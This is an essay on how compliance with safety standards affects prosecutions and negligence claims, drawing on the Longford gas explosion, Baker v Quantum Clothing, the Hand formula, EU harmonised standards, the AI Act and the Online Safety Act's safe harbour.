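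Staff were trying to stop a leak from another heat exchanger nearby by warming it, and shortly after noon they managed to restart a pump. Hot oil entered GP905, the sudden difference in temperature strained a weld, and the end of the vessel broke open. A cloud of vapour drifted about 170 metres to a set of gas-fired heaters and ignited. The explosion and fire killed Peter Wilson and John Lowery and injured eight others. Firefighters needed two days to put the fire out. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* reports that the accident affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about $1.3 billion.

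The Victorian government appointed a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, which heard evidence for 53 days. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* (1999) reported its main conclusion, that the ultimate cause was Esso's failure to give its employees the knowledge to deal with what happened that day. Neither their training nor the operating manual for Gas Plant 1 covered the loss of hot oil. The Coroner noted that an out-of-date manual, the Red Book, contained an instruction to shut down part of the plant if the oil stopped flowing. Nobody was using it, and it did not explain the danger.

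Esso's own procedures provided for hazard and operability studies, in which a team works through a plant asking what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature dropped. Esso did these studies on the other two gas plants in 1994. It planned one for Gas Plant 1 in 1995 and budgeted for it every year until 1998, but never did it, and gave the commission no satisfactory reason. The commissioners thought it inconceivable that a study would have missed the factors behind the accident. Esso also failed to investigate an incident on 28 August 1998, four weeks before the explosion, in which the same unit lost its oil circulation and became dangerously cold.

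The commissioners accepted that OIMS might be world class on paper. But they found it repetitive, circular and in places impenetrable, and had the impression that its administration had become separate from the work in the plant. They concluded that the assessment team's method must have been flawed, because the team had missed serious gaps in risk assessment, training and operating procedures. The Coroner later wrote that Esso's systems "were either not implemented or audited to ensure effective and ongoing compliance". The criticism of the auditing is a little harsh, since an external team had examined the company only months before the explosion. The commission's explanation, that the team examined the company and missed the problems, is more worrying.

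Victoria then prosecuted Esso under its Occupational Health and Safety Act 1985, which required employers to provide a safe working environment "so far as is practicable". According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Australian court convicts Esso for Longford gas plant explosion* (2001), the company pleaded not guilty to all charges and faced fines of up to A$2.75 million. After a four-month trial, a jury convicted it on 11 counts, ten for breaching its duty to employees and one for exposing other people to risk.

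In July 2001 Justice Cummins fined Esso a total of A$2 million. He imposed the maximum fine on two counts: failing to carry out any hazard identification at Gas Plant 1, and failing to train employees about the danger of equipment becoming too cold. He judged the company by what it ought to have known about the plant, so its ignorance of the hazard was no excuse. He remarked that only one man at the site that morning had understood the danger, a maintenance fitter named Vandersteen, who left on his bicycle just before the explosion. Vandersteen had learned about the danger in the navy rather than from Esso.

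Justice Cummins gave Esso some credit for its safety awards and for long periods without an injury that kept anyone off work. He weighed this against three earlier safety convictions and what he saw as the company's failure to accept responsibility. During the Royal Commission, Esso had suggested that some employees had the information they needed to prevent the explosion and had failed to act on it. Cummins held that the events "were the responsibility of Esso; no one else".

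One accident cannot show how often a favourable audit misses a fatal hazard, and investigators who know which vessel broke can see the warning signs more easily than auditors could. But the legal lesson does not depend on hindsight, because the charges concerned particular omissions at Gas Plant 1, such as failures to identify hazards and provide training. A report that Esso had applied its system well across the company did not rebut those charges.

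The commission also criticised the Victorian government for not requiring Esso to submit a safety report on the plant's hazards. Esso Australia's *Longford Crude Oil Stabilisation and Gas Plants Safety Case Summary* shows that the plant is now a licensed major hazard facility with a safety case, a document in which the operator sets out its major hazards and how it controls them. It is unlawful to run such a plant without a licence, whereas a company that loses a certificate can carry on working.

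### Sentencing after a conviction

The credit Esso received for its safety record suggests that evidence of good management can help a company even after it has been found guilty. Courts in England and Wales have followed a sentencing guideline for health and safety offences since 2016. The judge assesses culpability, meaning how blameworthy the company was, then the harm it risked, and uses the company's turnover to find a starting point for the fine.

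A company's management system affects how culpable it is judged to be. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *New sentencing guidelines for health and safety offences*, culpability is highest for a deliberate breach or flagrant disregard for the law, and lowest for a company that made significant efforts to deal with the risk, though they proved inadequate on the occasion. The cases in between include a company that had systems but did not follow them well enough. A certificate could support a claim to low culpability if the audit records show that staff worked on the risk that caused the harm. The same records could also count against the company, because ignoring concerns raised by employees or others is a sign of high culpability, and an auditor's warning that nobody acted on could be such a concern.

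For the most serious offence by a company with a turnover of £50 million or more, the guideline's starting point is £4 million and its range extends to £10 million. Companies whose turnover greatly exceeds £50 million can receive larger fines. The guideline gives no range for them, and the British Safety Council's *Sentencing for health and safety offences* reports that this has led judges to take different approaches.

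The judge then adjusts the figure for aggravating and mitigating factors. *Increasing Fines for Health & Safety Offences*, by the compliance company Alcumus, gives a clean record and normally effective safety procedures as examples of mitigating factors, and a poor safety record as an example of an aggravating one. A certificate is some evidence of effective procedures, although by this stage the company has been found to have fallen short in at least one respect. A guilty plea can then reduce the fine by up to a third.

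Suppose a judge starts with a fine of £4 million and takes off £600,000 for the company's procedures and clean record. An early guilty plea would then reduce the remaining £3.4 million to about £2.27 million. The plea saves the company nearly twice as much as the mitigation does, and the company still has a criminal conviction.

### Do certified workplaces have fewer injuries?

An inspector or judge has good reason to give a certificate some weight only if certified workplaces tend to be safer. Most of the research concerns OHSAS 18001, the standard that ISO 45001 replaced. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied this question in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* because the standard requires only processes and procedures, so a certificate might be unrelated to how many people are hurt. According to the working-paper version, *Do Management System Standards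 Indicate Superior Performance*, they combined confidential records from some of the world's largest certification companies with detailed injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so they did not have to ask companies how safe they were.

In *Do Management Systems Really Improve Health and Safety Performance*, BSI cites the research as showing a 20% improvement among companies that adopted the standard. BSI credits the standard with the whole difference, but it sells certification and so has an interest in presenting the result favourably. Part of any such difference may come from selection, since well-run companies with few accidents may be more willing to apply for a certificate, and more likely to get one, than companies where people are often hurt.

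Selection, the possibility that safer companies are more likely to seek certification, matters much less to an inspector than to a government thinking of requiring certification. If certified workplaces have fewer injuries, a certificate is useful to an inspector whether the system made the workplace safer or it was already safe. The government has more reason to worry, because a careless company that is forced to obtain a certificate may not improve at all. Researchers can reduce the effect of selection by following the same workplaces before and after certification and comparing them with similar uncertified ones. They cannot easily remove it, because a company may appoint a better safety manager and apply for its certificate in the same year.

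Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, examined change over time at 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets. They used an event study, which compares a firm's performance around an event with what would otherwise have been expected. Safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability all improved after certification. The gains were larger at firms with complex operations and at those where a fault in one step spreads quickly to the next. The sales growth may have come from customers who insist on a certificate. But because so many things improved together, better management may also have caused all the improvements, as well as the certification itself.

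Results from six Iranian companies are less encouraging. Injuries were not significantly lower in the years when a company held a certificate, and safety improved after certification at only one of the three certified companies. Six companies are too few to overturn the American findings, but these results show that certification does not improve safety at every firm, even if it does on average.

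A 20% difference would also leave many certified workplaces more dangerous than many uncertified ones. If uncertified workplaces of a certain kind had an average of five injuries a year for every 100 workers, certified ones would have four. An inspector choosing which of two unfamiliar factories to visit first could reasonably take the certificate into account. But the average for certified factories is of almost no use to an inspector who can see the unguarded press.

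Injury statistics also consist mostly of common accidents such as falls, cuts and strained backs, because explosions are too rare to affect the figures much. A company can become very good at preventing common accidents without learning anything about the rare ones. Esso had won awards for its safety record before the Longford explosion.

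## Does following a standard, or one's own rules, defeat a negligence claim?

Prosecuting an employer does little for an injured worker, who normally has to sue for negligence to get full compensation. The employer will then cite the standards it followed. British and American courts treat following a standard as evidence that the employer took reasonable care, and sometimes that is enough to win the case. But it is not a defence in itself, and following a limit the employer chose is much weaker evidence than following an official one.

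### What the injured person has to prove

A negligence claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and so caused damage of a kind the law compensates.

The duty of care is rarely in dispute when a company physically injures someone. Employers owe this duty to their workers. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), in the United States a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Standards matter mainly to whether the company breached its duty, because they help a court decide what a reasonable company would have done.

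In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, the 2011 case about factory noise, workers in the knitting industry of Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire brought seven test claims against four companies. Six failed because the workers could not show that noise in those jobs had damaged their hearing. Mrs Baker showed that it had slightly damaged hers, and the trial judge would have awarded her £5,000, but she lost at trial on breach because her employer had kept the noise within the limit in an official code.

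In an earlier case about train drivers, the Court of Appeal had suggested that an employee exposed to less than 90 decibels must show why the employer owed a duty at all. Lord Mance rejected this in *Baker*, saying that an employer certainly owes a duty of care and that the question is what it must do to discharge it. This matters because a defendant that owes no duty wins however careless it was, whereas one that relies on a standard to show it took care must let the court examine whether the standard was good enough.

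Until 2013, a British employee injured by a breach of most safety regulations could sue for the breach itself, without proving that the employer had been careless. In *Stark v Post Office* (2000), a postman was thrown over his handlebars when part of his bicycle's front brake snapped. The Post Office had to compensate him even though no inspection would have revealed the defect. Section 69 of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 removed this right for later breaches, except where regulations provide otherwise. The 1974 Act had never allowed people to claim damages for a breach of its general duties. Most injured workers in Great Britain must therefore now prove negligence, although the safety regulations remain useful evidence of what a reasonable employer would do.

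A certificate helps an employer somewhat more in a negligence claim than in a prosecution under the 1974 Act, because the burden of proof is on the worker rather than the employer. The worker has to identify what the employer should have done and prove that a reasonable employer would have done it. Evidence of a well-run safety system may tip a close case in the employer's favour.

### The tugs without radios

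In March 1928 two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Hampton Roads in Virginia, towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast. A storm broke on 9 March and two of the barges sank. Radio stations had broadcast forecasts of bad weather along the coast the day before, but neither tug had a working receiver.

The cargo owners argued that the tugs should have carried effective radios and taken shelter behind the Delaware breakwater. The tugs' owner replied that the weather and the barometer had given no cause for alarm until the tugs were far past the breakwater, according to the trial decision, *The T.J. Hooper* (S.D.N.Y. 1931). On causation, however, H2O's *The T.J. Hooper* notes evidence that the captains would have turned back if they had heard the forecasts. Four other tugs on the same route had reliable radios and avoided the storm, according to Casebriefs, a website for law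 students.

In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held a tug owner liable for operating without working radios. The owner's best point was that few tug companies supplied them, and Judge Learned Hand found that only one line did, while the others left the matter to their crews. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but he said that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that the courts must finally decide what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable if the crew maintained it, and a great protection to the barges. Strictly, Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy, but American courts treat his opinion as a leading authority on negligence.

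A trade may be slow to adopt a precaution because the company that would pay for it often does not bear the loss when it is missing. For example, a tug company would have to buy the radio, while someone else owns the coal it tows. The first company to fit radios also bears a cost that its competitors avoid, so every company has a reason to wait, and their delay becomes the custom. If following custom always defeated a negligence claim, a trade could protect itself from liability by collectively doing too little.

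In a 1992 study of the case, the legal scholar Richard Epstein argued that courts should generally defer to custom where the parties deal with each other by contract, because customers can ask for more protection and pay for it. He also pointed to the trial judge's finding that coastal tugs used radio almost universally. If that was right, the owner had fallen below the custom of its trade and Hand had no need to override it. Epstein's argument is persuasive for owners of coal, who can choose between tug companies. It is weaker for a teenager starting work in a noisy factory, and it does not apply to a bystander, who has no contract.

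Hand put the comparison of risk and cost into a formula in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the employee who looked after it was ashore. Hand wrote B for the burden of a precaution, P for the probability of the accident and L for the loss it would cause. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Suppose a $500 radio would remove a 1 in 100 chance of losing coal worth $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000, so the tug company should buy the radio.

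At $1,500 the radio would cost more than the expected loss, so leaving it out would not be negligent under Hand's formula. A British employer that has to show gross disproportion under the 1974 Act could not rely on so small a difference.

Courts seldom have figures this clean. British judges weigh the same things in negligence claims, but without the formula.

### Custom and statute in American law

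The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises American case law in Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. Under section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* (2010), a defendant that followed custom, meaning it did what others in its position do, can offer this as evidence of care, though a court may still find it negligent. If it departed from custom in a way that increased the risk, the claimant can offer that as evidence of negligence, but the court does not have to find for the claimant.

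Section 16 takes a similar approach to legislation. Complying with a relevant statute is evidence of care, but a defendant may still have been negligent if it should have taken further precautions. For example, a railway may put up the warning sign that a statute requires at a level crossing. If trees hide approaching trains from drivers, a jury could decide that the railway should also have installed a bell. The railway has a complete defence only if installing the bell would have broken a statute.

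Breaking a statute affects a negligence claim more than complying with one does. Under section 14, a defendant that breaks a statute designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred is negligent unless it has a recognised excuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues find a similar imbalance. Courts generally treat a failure to meet industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, but compliance with regulations is usually necessary but not enough. This makes sense if a rule sets only a legal minimum and its drafters did not consider every danger.

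ISO 45001 is not a statute, and it is evidence of custom only in trades where companies generally follow it. Even there, a claimant will usually complain about one missing precaution, such as a guard or a bell.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) go further with the tug case in *Catastrophic Liability*, arguing that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force because American courts ask what is reasonable and not merely what is common. A voluntary standard can be evidence of what is reasonable, but "legal force" is too strong, because a jury may decide that reasonable care required more or less than the standard. Hand also had no published standard on radios to apply. He required more than the trade's usual practice because radios were a cheap and effective precaution.

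### The official noise limit in *Baker*

*Baker v Quantum Clothing* is the best authority for a company that followed a standard and then faced a claim. Mrs Baker began work in a factory in 1971, when she was 15. Until 1989 she probably worked in noise that averaged 85 decibels over an eight-hour day, or very slightly more. The official limit was 90. Sound energy doubles about every three decibels, so noise at 90 has roughly three times the energy of noise at 85.

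The Department of Employment published the 90-decibel limit in a code of practice in 1972. An expert sub-committee had spent a year preparing the code, using new research on noise and deafness, and the committee that recommended it included representatives of employers and workers. The code described its limits as the maximum acceptable levels, not as desirable ones, and warned that they might not remove all risk because some people's hearing is more easily damaged.

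By 1976 employers could estimate that remaining risk using an international standard, ISO 1999, and a British one, BS 5330. Neither standard set a limit. BS 5330 stated that setting one meant weighing the risk against other factors, which was outside its scope, and referred readers to the government's code.

The European Commission proposed a limit of 85 decibels in 1982 but withdrew the proposal two years later. A milder directive followed in 1986. It required workers to wear ear protectors above 90 decibels, but employers only had to make them available above 85. The British government published its plans for new regulations in 1987, and the regulations took effect on 1 January 1990. The dispute was about when, before that date, a reasonable employer would have started to protect workers exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. The judges gave very different answers:

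| Judges | Average employers liable from | Courtaulds and Pretty Polly liable from |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge (2007) and Supreme Court majority (2011) | January 1990 | January 1985 |
| Court of Appeal (2009), in negligence | January 1988 | Late 1983 |
| Court of Appeal (2009), under the Factories Act 1961 | January 1978 | January 1978 |
| Supreme Court dissent (2011) | Late 1970s | Late 1970s |

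Courtaulds owned Meridian, one of the companies in the case. The Court of Appeal also included Mrs Baker's own employer among the companies liable in negligence from late 1983, but the Supreme Court treated it as an average employer.

The majority upheld the trial judge's view that expecting ordinary employers to disregard clear official guidance would set "too high a standard". The evidence showed that almost everyone responsible for controlling noise worked to a limit of 90 decibels. HSE and the factory inspectors concentrated on workers exposed to more than that. In 1975 an inspector measured 89 decibels at Pretty Polly and recommended no action. Engineers advised employers to work to the same limit until the late 1980s, and the University of Southampton's noise unit used it as the criterion in 1976 seminars for company lawyers, insurers and safety officers.

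Lord Mance also doubted that employers could have found a better limit in the statistics. According to the tables in BS 5330, 40 years of exposure at 86 decibels would increase the proportion of 60-year-olds with a certain degree of hearing loss by 6 percentage points. The increase was 5 points at 85 decibels and 4 at 84, so the figures showed no obvious cutoff. If any measurable risk called for action, employers would have had to protect people from noise as low as about 80 decibels. Somebody had to decide how much risk was acceptable, and the government had done so.

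Lord Dyson, who agreed with the result, said that no rule of law makes an official code the standard of care. Following a code might not be a defence if, for example, interested parties had lobbied to weaken it, if it covered a field in which workers, unions, employers and legislators had long been apathetic about the danger, or if it had fallen behind technology and scientific understanding. He found none of these problems with the 1972 code.

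Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented. They thought an employer relying on the code also had to heed its warning. The minister's foreword had called the code a "blueprint for action", and Lord Kerr said it was "certainly not a blueprint for inaction". From 1976 employers could have worked out roughly how many of their workers would lose some hearing. In findings that nobody challenged, the trial judge had concluded that noise in the high 80s would, after long enough exposure, cause significant hearing loss in at least a substantial minority, and that there was no evidence that cost or difficulty was a good reason not to offer ear protection below 90 decibels.

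Lord Kerr criticised the engineers' evidence. One of them, Mr Bramer, accepted that his advice would have answered the request "Tell us how to comply with legislation and the Code of Practice". It would not have told an employer how to avoid foreseeable harm to its workers. Lord Kerr thought that employers should have asked about the harm, and found it remarkable that they could escape liability by not asking.

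The dissent is more persuasive on risk and cost. Ear protectors were cheap and prevented permanent damage. Lord Mance fairly replied that Mrs Baker worked at about 86 decibels, where the risk was lower than in the high 80s, but that does not explain why her employer could not have offered her protectors. The majority's better argument is one of fairness, that an ordinary employer which accepted the government's judgment, with the approval of inspectors and professional advisers, was not careless by the standards of its time. O'Leary reports that employers and insurers welcomed the decision as a victory for common sense, though he found it unsatisfactory in some crucial areas.

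### Employers that knew more

The Supreme Court judges all accepted the basic test of negligence from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968) (*Stokes v GKN*). Mr Stokes, a toolsetter, had spent years leaning over oily machines and died of scrotal cancer. The company's factory doctor knew that the oil could cause this cancer but had decided against warning the workers or examining them regularly. Mr Stokes's widow won her claim.

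Under the test in *Stokes*, an employer may follow a recognised and general practice that has continued for a substantial period without mishap, unless it is clearly bad in light of common sense or newer knowledge. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date with it. An employer with "greater than average knowledge of the risks" may have to take greater than average precautions.

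In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), a case about deafness among shipyard workers, Mr Justice Mustill added that courts should be slow to blame an employer for "not ploughing a lone furrow". But he said that an employer does not escape liability simply by proving that others were just as negligent. This second point is close to Hand's view of the tug companies.

The trial judge in *Baker* found that Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had greater than average knowledge by the beginning of 1983. In the first half of that year, Courtaulds' lawyers and medical officer circulated a memorandum strongly recommending ear protectors for everyone exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. Courtaulds had also opposed the European limit of 85 decibels because of its cost, but had not denied that such noise was harmful. An internal Pretty Polly memorandum of December 1982 put the risk of hearing damage after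 40 years at 10% for noise of 85 decibels and zero for 80. The judge allowed both companies two years to act on what they knew, so they became potentially liable from 1985.

Mrs Baker's employer also knew something of the danger. Its insurer had surveyed her factory in June 1983 and suggested ear protection in areas above 87 decibels, and one of the employer's managers knew of the European proposal. But the group's factories ran largely independently and had no central safety department, and the judge found that management understood the danger no better than most employers did. There was no evidence that anyone at Guy Warwick, a small clothing company also in the case, had heard of the code. The judge treated that company as an average employer too.

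Lord Mance thought it wrong to treat the two larger companies differently from other employers. They had learned nothing that was not already public, he argued, and had only taken the danger more seriously. Holding them liable earlier "blames them for ploughing a lone furrow but not doing so deeply enough". Lord Dyson disagreed. Both companies had concluded that the official limit was no longer acceptable, and he thought this was enough to make them liable for failing to act. Lord Saville agreed with both judgments and did not choose between them on this point. The dissenters would have held every employer liable sooner, so Lord Mance's view had no majority and the trial judge's date of 1985 stood.

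### If the employer had chosen the limit itself

Suppose the government had never published a code and Mrs Baker's employer had set its own limit of 90 decibels. The company keeps careful records, measures the noise every year and never exceeds its limit.

Most of the majority's reasons for protecting the employer would then disappear. There would be no official guidance to follow, and no expert committee or minister would have judged the remaining risk acceptable. Inspectors and engineers would have had no national limit to recommend. Lord Dyson's warning about lobbying would also apply more strongly, because an interested party would have written the whole limit. The company would probably lose, because it would have known of a risk of permanent hearing loss and decided not to take a cheap step to reduce it.

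The company would have a better defence if other companies had independently adopted the same limit, because the limit might then be a recognised and general practice under *Stokes*. But the practice must also have continued for a substantial period without mishap. Mr Justice Mustill pointed out that leaving workers unprotected against excessive noise had never been without mishap. In a new industry such as AI, few practices have lasted long enough to pass this test.

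The Supreme Court considered an employer's own judgment of acceptable risk in *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016). Tracey Kennedy, a home carer in Glasgow, slipped on an icy path while visiting a client in December 2010. Her employer had rated the risk of slipping in bad weather as "tolerable" and advised its carers to wear suitable footwear. It had not properly considered footwear attachments that grip the ice, although these were available at modest cost and other employers supplied them. The court held the employer liable both in negligence and under safety regulations that still gave a right to damages at the time.

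A company's own limit can still help it in court if the reasoning behind the limit is good. A court may agree with the company's decision if the company estimated how likely and how serious the harm was, compared the available precautions, and recorded why it rejected some of them. Without that analysis, following the limit shows only that the company was consistent.

### A company's internal rules as evidence

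Claimants often rely on a company's own rules when its staff have broken them. If a supermarket's manual tells staff to mop up spills immediately and they leave a puddle for an hour, a customer who slips will want to use the manual as evidence. Courts generally allow this. The rule can show that the company knew of the danger and thought the precaution feasible, but it does not decide how much care the law required.

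The Indiana Supreme Court explained why in *Wal-Mart Stores v Wright* (2002). Ruth Ann Wright had slipped on a puddle in a store's outdoor garden area, and Wal-Mart's employee manual contained rules on spills. The trial judge told the jury that breaches of those rules tended to show what Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that the jury could consider the manual, but that the legal standard of care is objective and does not depend on what the company believes. A company may deliberately require more of its staff than the law requires.

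New York's highest court was stricter in *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005). Another audience member fell on Ms Gilson while returning to his seat after the lights went down, and she relied on the opera house's own procedures for seating people in the dark. The court held that breaking an internal rule cannot make a company liable if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

*Baker* also involved an internal figure. In 1984 an engineer surveying one of the group's factories wrote that company policy set the threshold at 85 decibels. If true, this would have suggested that the company had already rejected the official limit. After hearing from the manager concerned, the judge concluded that no such policy existed. The manager had wanted a margin of safety to keep noise below 90, and the engineer had probably misunderstood him. The judge used the document as evidence of what the company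 knew and did not treat 85 decibels as a standard it had imposed on itself.

Companies have long complained that they are penalized for being careful when their own rules are used as evidence against them. If a shop requires its floors to be checked every ten minutes and staff check them every twenty, a claimant can show the jury that the shop broke its own rule. A shop that requires hourly checks and does them has broken no rule, though its floors are more dangerous. The Minnesota Supreme Court found this so unfair in *Fonda v St Paul City Railway* (1898) that it excluded a streetcar company's rules from evidence. It reasoned that the law should encourage companies to ask more of their employees than the law requires, and that using the rules against them would discourage this.

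Most courts now admit a company's own safety rule as evidence but limit how the jury may use it. The company can explain that it set a strict rule so that customers would still be safe after ordinary lapses. If checking the floor every twenty minutes was reasonable, the company should win even if its rule required more frequent checks. A shop that requires only hourly checks gains no protection from its looser rule, because the court will ask whether an hour was too long. A strict rule that staff mostly follow should also prevent accidents and the lawsuits that follow from them. Still, a jury that has just heard that a company broke its own rule may find it hard to treat that as a separate question from whether the company was negligent.

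The courts have a weaker answer when the evidence is a company's own record of a danger. A company can explain a strict rule as excess caution, but it cannot explain a memorandum predicting that a tenth of its long-serving workers may lose hearing that way. The trial judge in *Baker* admitted that it was "not attractive" for companies with safety departments and medical officers to be worse off than ignorant ones, but he thought this inevitable under a test that depends on what each employer understood.

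Ramakrishnan raises a similar problem in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He expects the threat of liability to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, even though society depends heavily on these developers to discover them.

The law limits how far a company can benefit from ignorance. Under *Stokes*, a court considers what the employer ought to have known as well as what it knew, so a company that avoids looking for an obvious danger can still be liable. But knowing less can still delay liability. Mrs Baker's employer, which had no central safety department, could not be liable until five years after Courtaulds, whose medical officer had recommended ear protectors.

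## When does the law let compliance with a standard settle the question?

Courts treat compliance with a standard as evidence that a firm took enough care, unless a statute gives compliance a stronger effect. A legislature can tell courts to presume that a firm took enough care if it met the standard, or to treat proof of compliance as settling the question.

### What each legal device does to a claim

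Suppose a company followed a recognised standard, but its chatbot gave a user a dangerous answer about medicine and the user was badly hurt. If the standard is only admissible evidence, the court weighs it with the other evidence and the company can still lose. The government's noise code had this status in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, although it was strong enough evidence for most of the employers to win.

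Under a rebuttable presumption, the court must assume that the company took care unless the injured person shows otherwise. For ordinary products, Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if the relevant part of its design complied with a mandatory federal safety standard, but the injured person can rebut this by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public. Presumptions vary in strength, and in some American courts they disappear as soon as the other side produces credible evidence against them.

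An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the claimant proves every element of it, but the company has to prove that it met the defence's conditions. Ohio created one in 2018 for businesses accused of causing a data breach through poor security. The business has to show that its security programme reasonably conformed to one of several listed frameworks, which include the ISO/IEC 27000 family, whose best-known member is a management-system standard.

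Under deemed compliance, the law treats a firm that took certain measures as having performed its duty, so nobody can argue that the duty required more. The British Online Safety Act 2023 takes this approach. An immunity, by contrast, bars a class of claims against a class of defendants, sometimes without requiring them to have followed any standard.

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, as it did for some medical devices in *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008). It is the strongest mechanism because a state can repeal an immunity it granted, but only Congress can restore a state claim that a federal statute has displaced.

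| Device | Effect if the company followed the standard | How the other side can still win |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | The court weighs it with the other evidence | Show that reasonable care required more |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that the company took care | Produce enough evidence to the contrary |
| Affirmative defence | The company wins if it proves every condition | Show that the company missed a condition |
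| Deemed compliance | The company has performed the duty | Show that it left out a required measure, or rely on another duty |
| Immunity | The court dismisses the claim | Show that the immunity does not cover the claim |
| Preemption | The state rule has no effect | Show that the state rule asks for nothing beyond federal law |

People often call an affirmative defence or a deemed-compliance rule a safe harbour, meaning a rule that protects parties from liability if they have met stated conditions.

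The table ranks the devices by their effect on the claims they cover, but the range of claims a device covers can matter more. A presumption that applies in every negligence case may be worth more to a company than deemed compliance with a single regulator's rules.

### Harmonised standards in the European Union

EU product laws usually state what a product must achieve in broad terms and leave the technical detail to standards. A standard acquires legal force in stages:

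1. The European Commission asks one or more of the three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard that supports a particular law.
2. A technical committee drafts it. Most of the experts come from industry. At CEN and CENELEC the national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, vote on the final text.
3. The Commission checks whether the standard satisfies its request and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the *Official Journal of the European Union*.
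4. From then on, regulators must presume that a product which conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

A manufacturer may meet the requirements another way, but it must then show that its solution works. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission can withdraw its reference.

Private bodies therefore write the text, and the Commission decides whether it has legal effect. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the European Court of Justice relied on the Commission's role when it held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The case concerned a Dublin youth centre whose floors and ceilings had cracked, allegedly because the stone beneath it contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The court also held that the presumption, which helps manufacturers sell their products across the EU,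 did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the stone was good enough under the law on sale of goods.

The AI Act applies the same method to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. National authorities can still act under Article 82 against a system that complies with the Act but presents a risk. A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models.

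The European draft standard on AI risk management lets providers decide what level of risk is acceptable. While it remains a draft, following it creates no legal presumption of compliance. But if the Commission accepted a final version on those terms, a provider could gain that presumption by applying a limit it had chosen itself, even though the Commission had reviewed only the procedure for choosing limits.

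### Codes under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act requires search engines, and services where users share content with each other, to protect people from illegal content and to protect children from harmful material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It also writes codes of practice that recommend particular measures.

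Under section 49 of the Act, a provider of a regulated user-to-user or search service "is to be treated as complying with a relevant duty" if it takes the measures that a code recommends for that duty. It need only take the measures relevant to its service. In *Our approach to developing Codes measures*, Ofcom compares the codes to a safe harbour.

A provider may choose other measures instead. Ofcom must then consider how far those measures extend to all the areas of the service that the duty covers and, where appropriate, whether they protect users' privacy and freedom of expression. The provider must also record its alternatives and explain how they meet the duty, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Online safety* (2025), its summary of the children's codes that took effect on 25 July 2025.

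Section 49 gives online providers statutory protection if they follow a code, whereas employers get no such protection for following an approved code under the Health and Safety at Work Act. Unlike the American rule in *UAW v General Dynamics*, section 49 makes no exception for a provider that knows the code is inadequate.

Section 49 does not cover the duty to assess risk, so a provider must still carry out its own assessment. Suppose a messaging service finds that adults are using a new feature to contact children, and the code recommends nothing that would stop them. If the service has taken every relevant measure in the code, section 49 treats it as complying with its duty to protect children from harm online. The service must identify the danger, but this part of the Act gives it no legal reason to go beyond the code.

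Critics fear that firms will therefore do only what the code lists, in which case its gaps matter a great deal. The 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigns for children's safety online, complained in *Holes not fixed* that many gaps in Ofcom's draft code on illegal content remained in the final version. It said the draft had fallen short of "the ambition, spirit and intent" of the Act and wanted Ofcom to focus on corporate responsibility and services that are safe by design.

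The argument for section 49 is that firms need certainty. Ofcom estimates that the Act covers more than 100,000 services, many of them small. A volunteer who runs a gardening forum cannot easily work out which measures are "proportionate", and could face a large fine for guessing wrong. With a list of measures, the volunteer knows what is enough to comply. Ofcom can also check compliance with a list far more easily than it can judge thousands of individual safety plans.

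This argument is good for the gardening forum but much weaker for the largest platforms, which employ safety researchers and often learn of a new danger before Ofcom does. Ofcom can amend its codes, but children remain exposed to the danger until it does. Parliament could have kept the certainty for most firms and withdrawn it from a provider that knows of a serious risk that the code does not cover.

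At least Ofcom, not the firms, writes the list. It must consult widely when drafting the codes, and for the codes on illegal content *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services* requires it to consult experts in criminal law enforcement and national security. Each new code then goes to the Secretary of State and to Parliament, which can reject it, so the public knows who is responsible if the measures are too weak.

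### Why approval blocked one claim and not another

Federal approval of a product blocks some state lawsuits in the United States. Whether it blocks a particular suit depends heavily on the wording of the statute and on what the manufacturer could have changed, as two Supreme Court decisions made a year apart show.

In 1996 a doctor treated Charles Riegel's blocked coronary artery with a balloon catheter made by Medtronic. The label said not to use it in arteries like his, and the doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, claiming among other things that the company had designed and labelled the catheter negligently.

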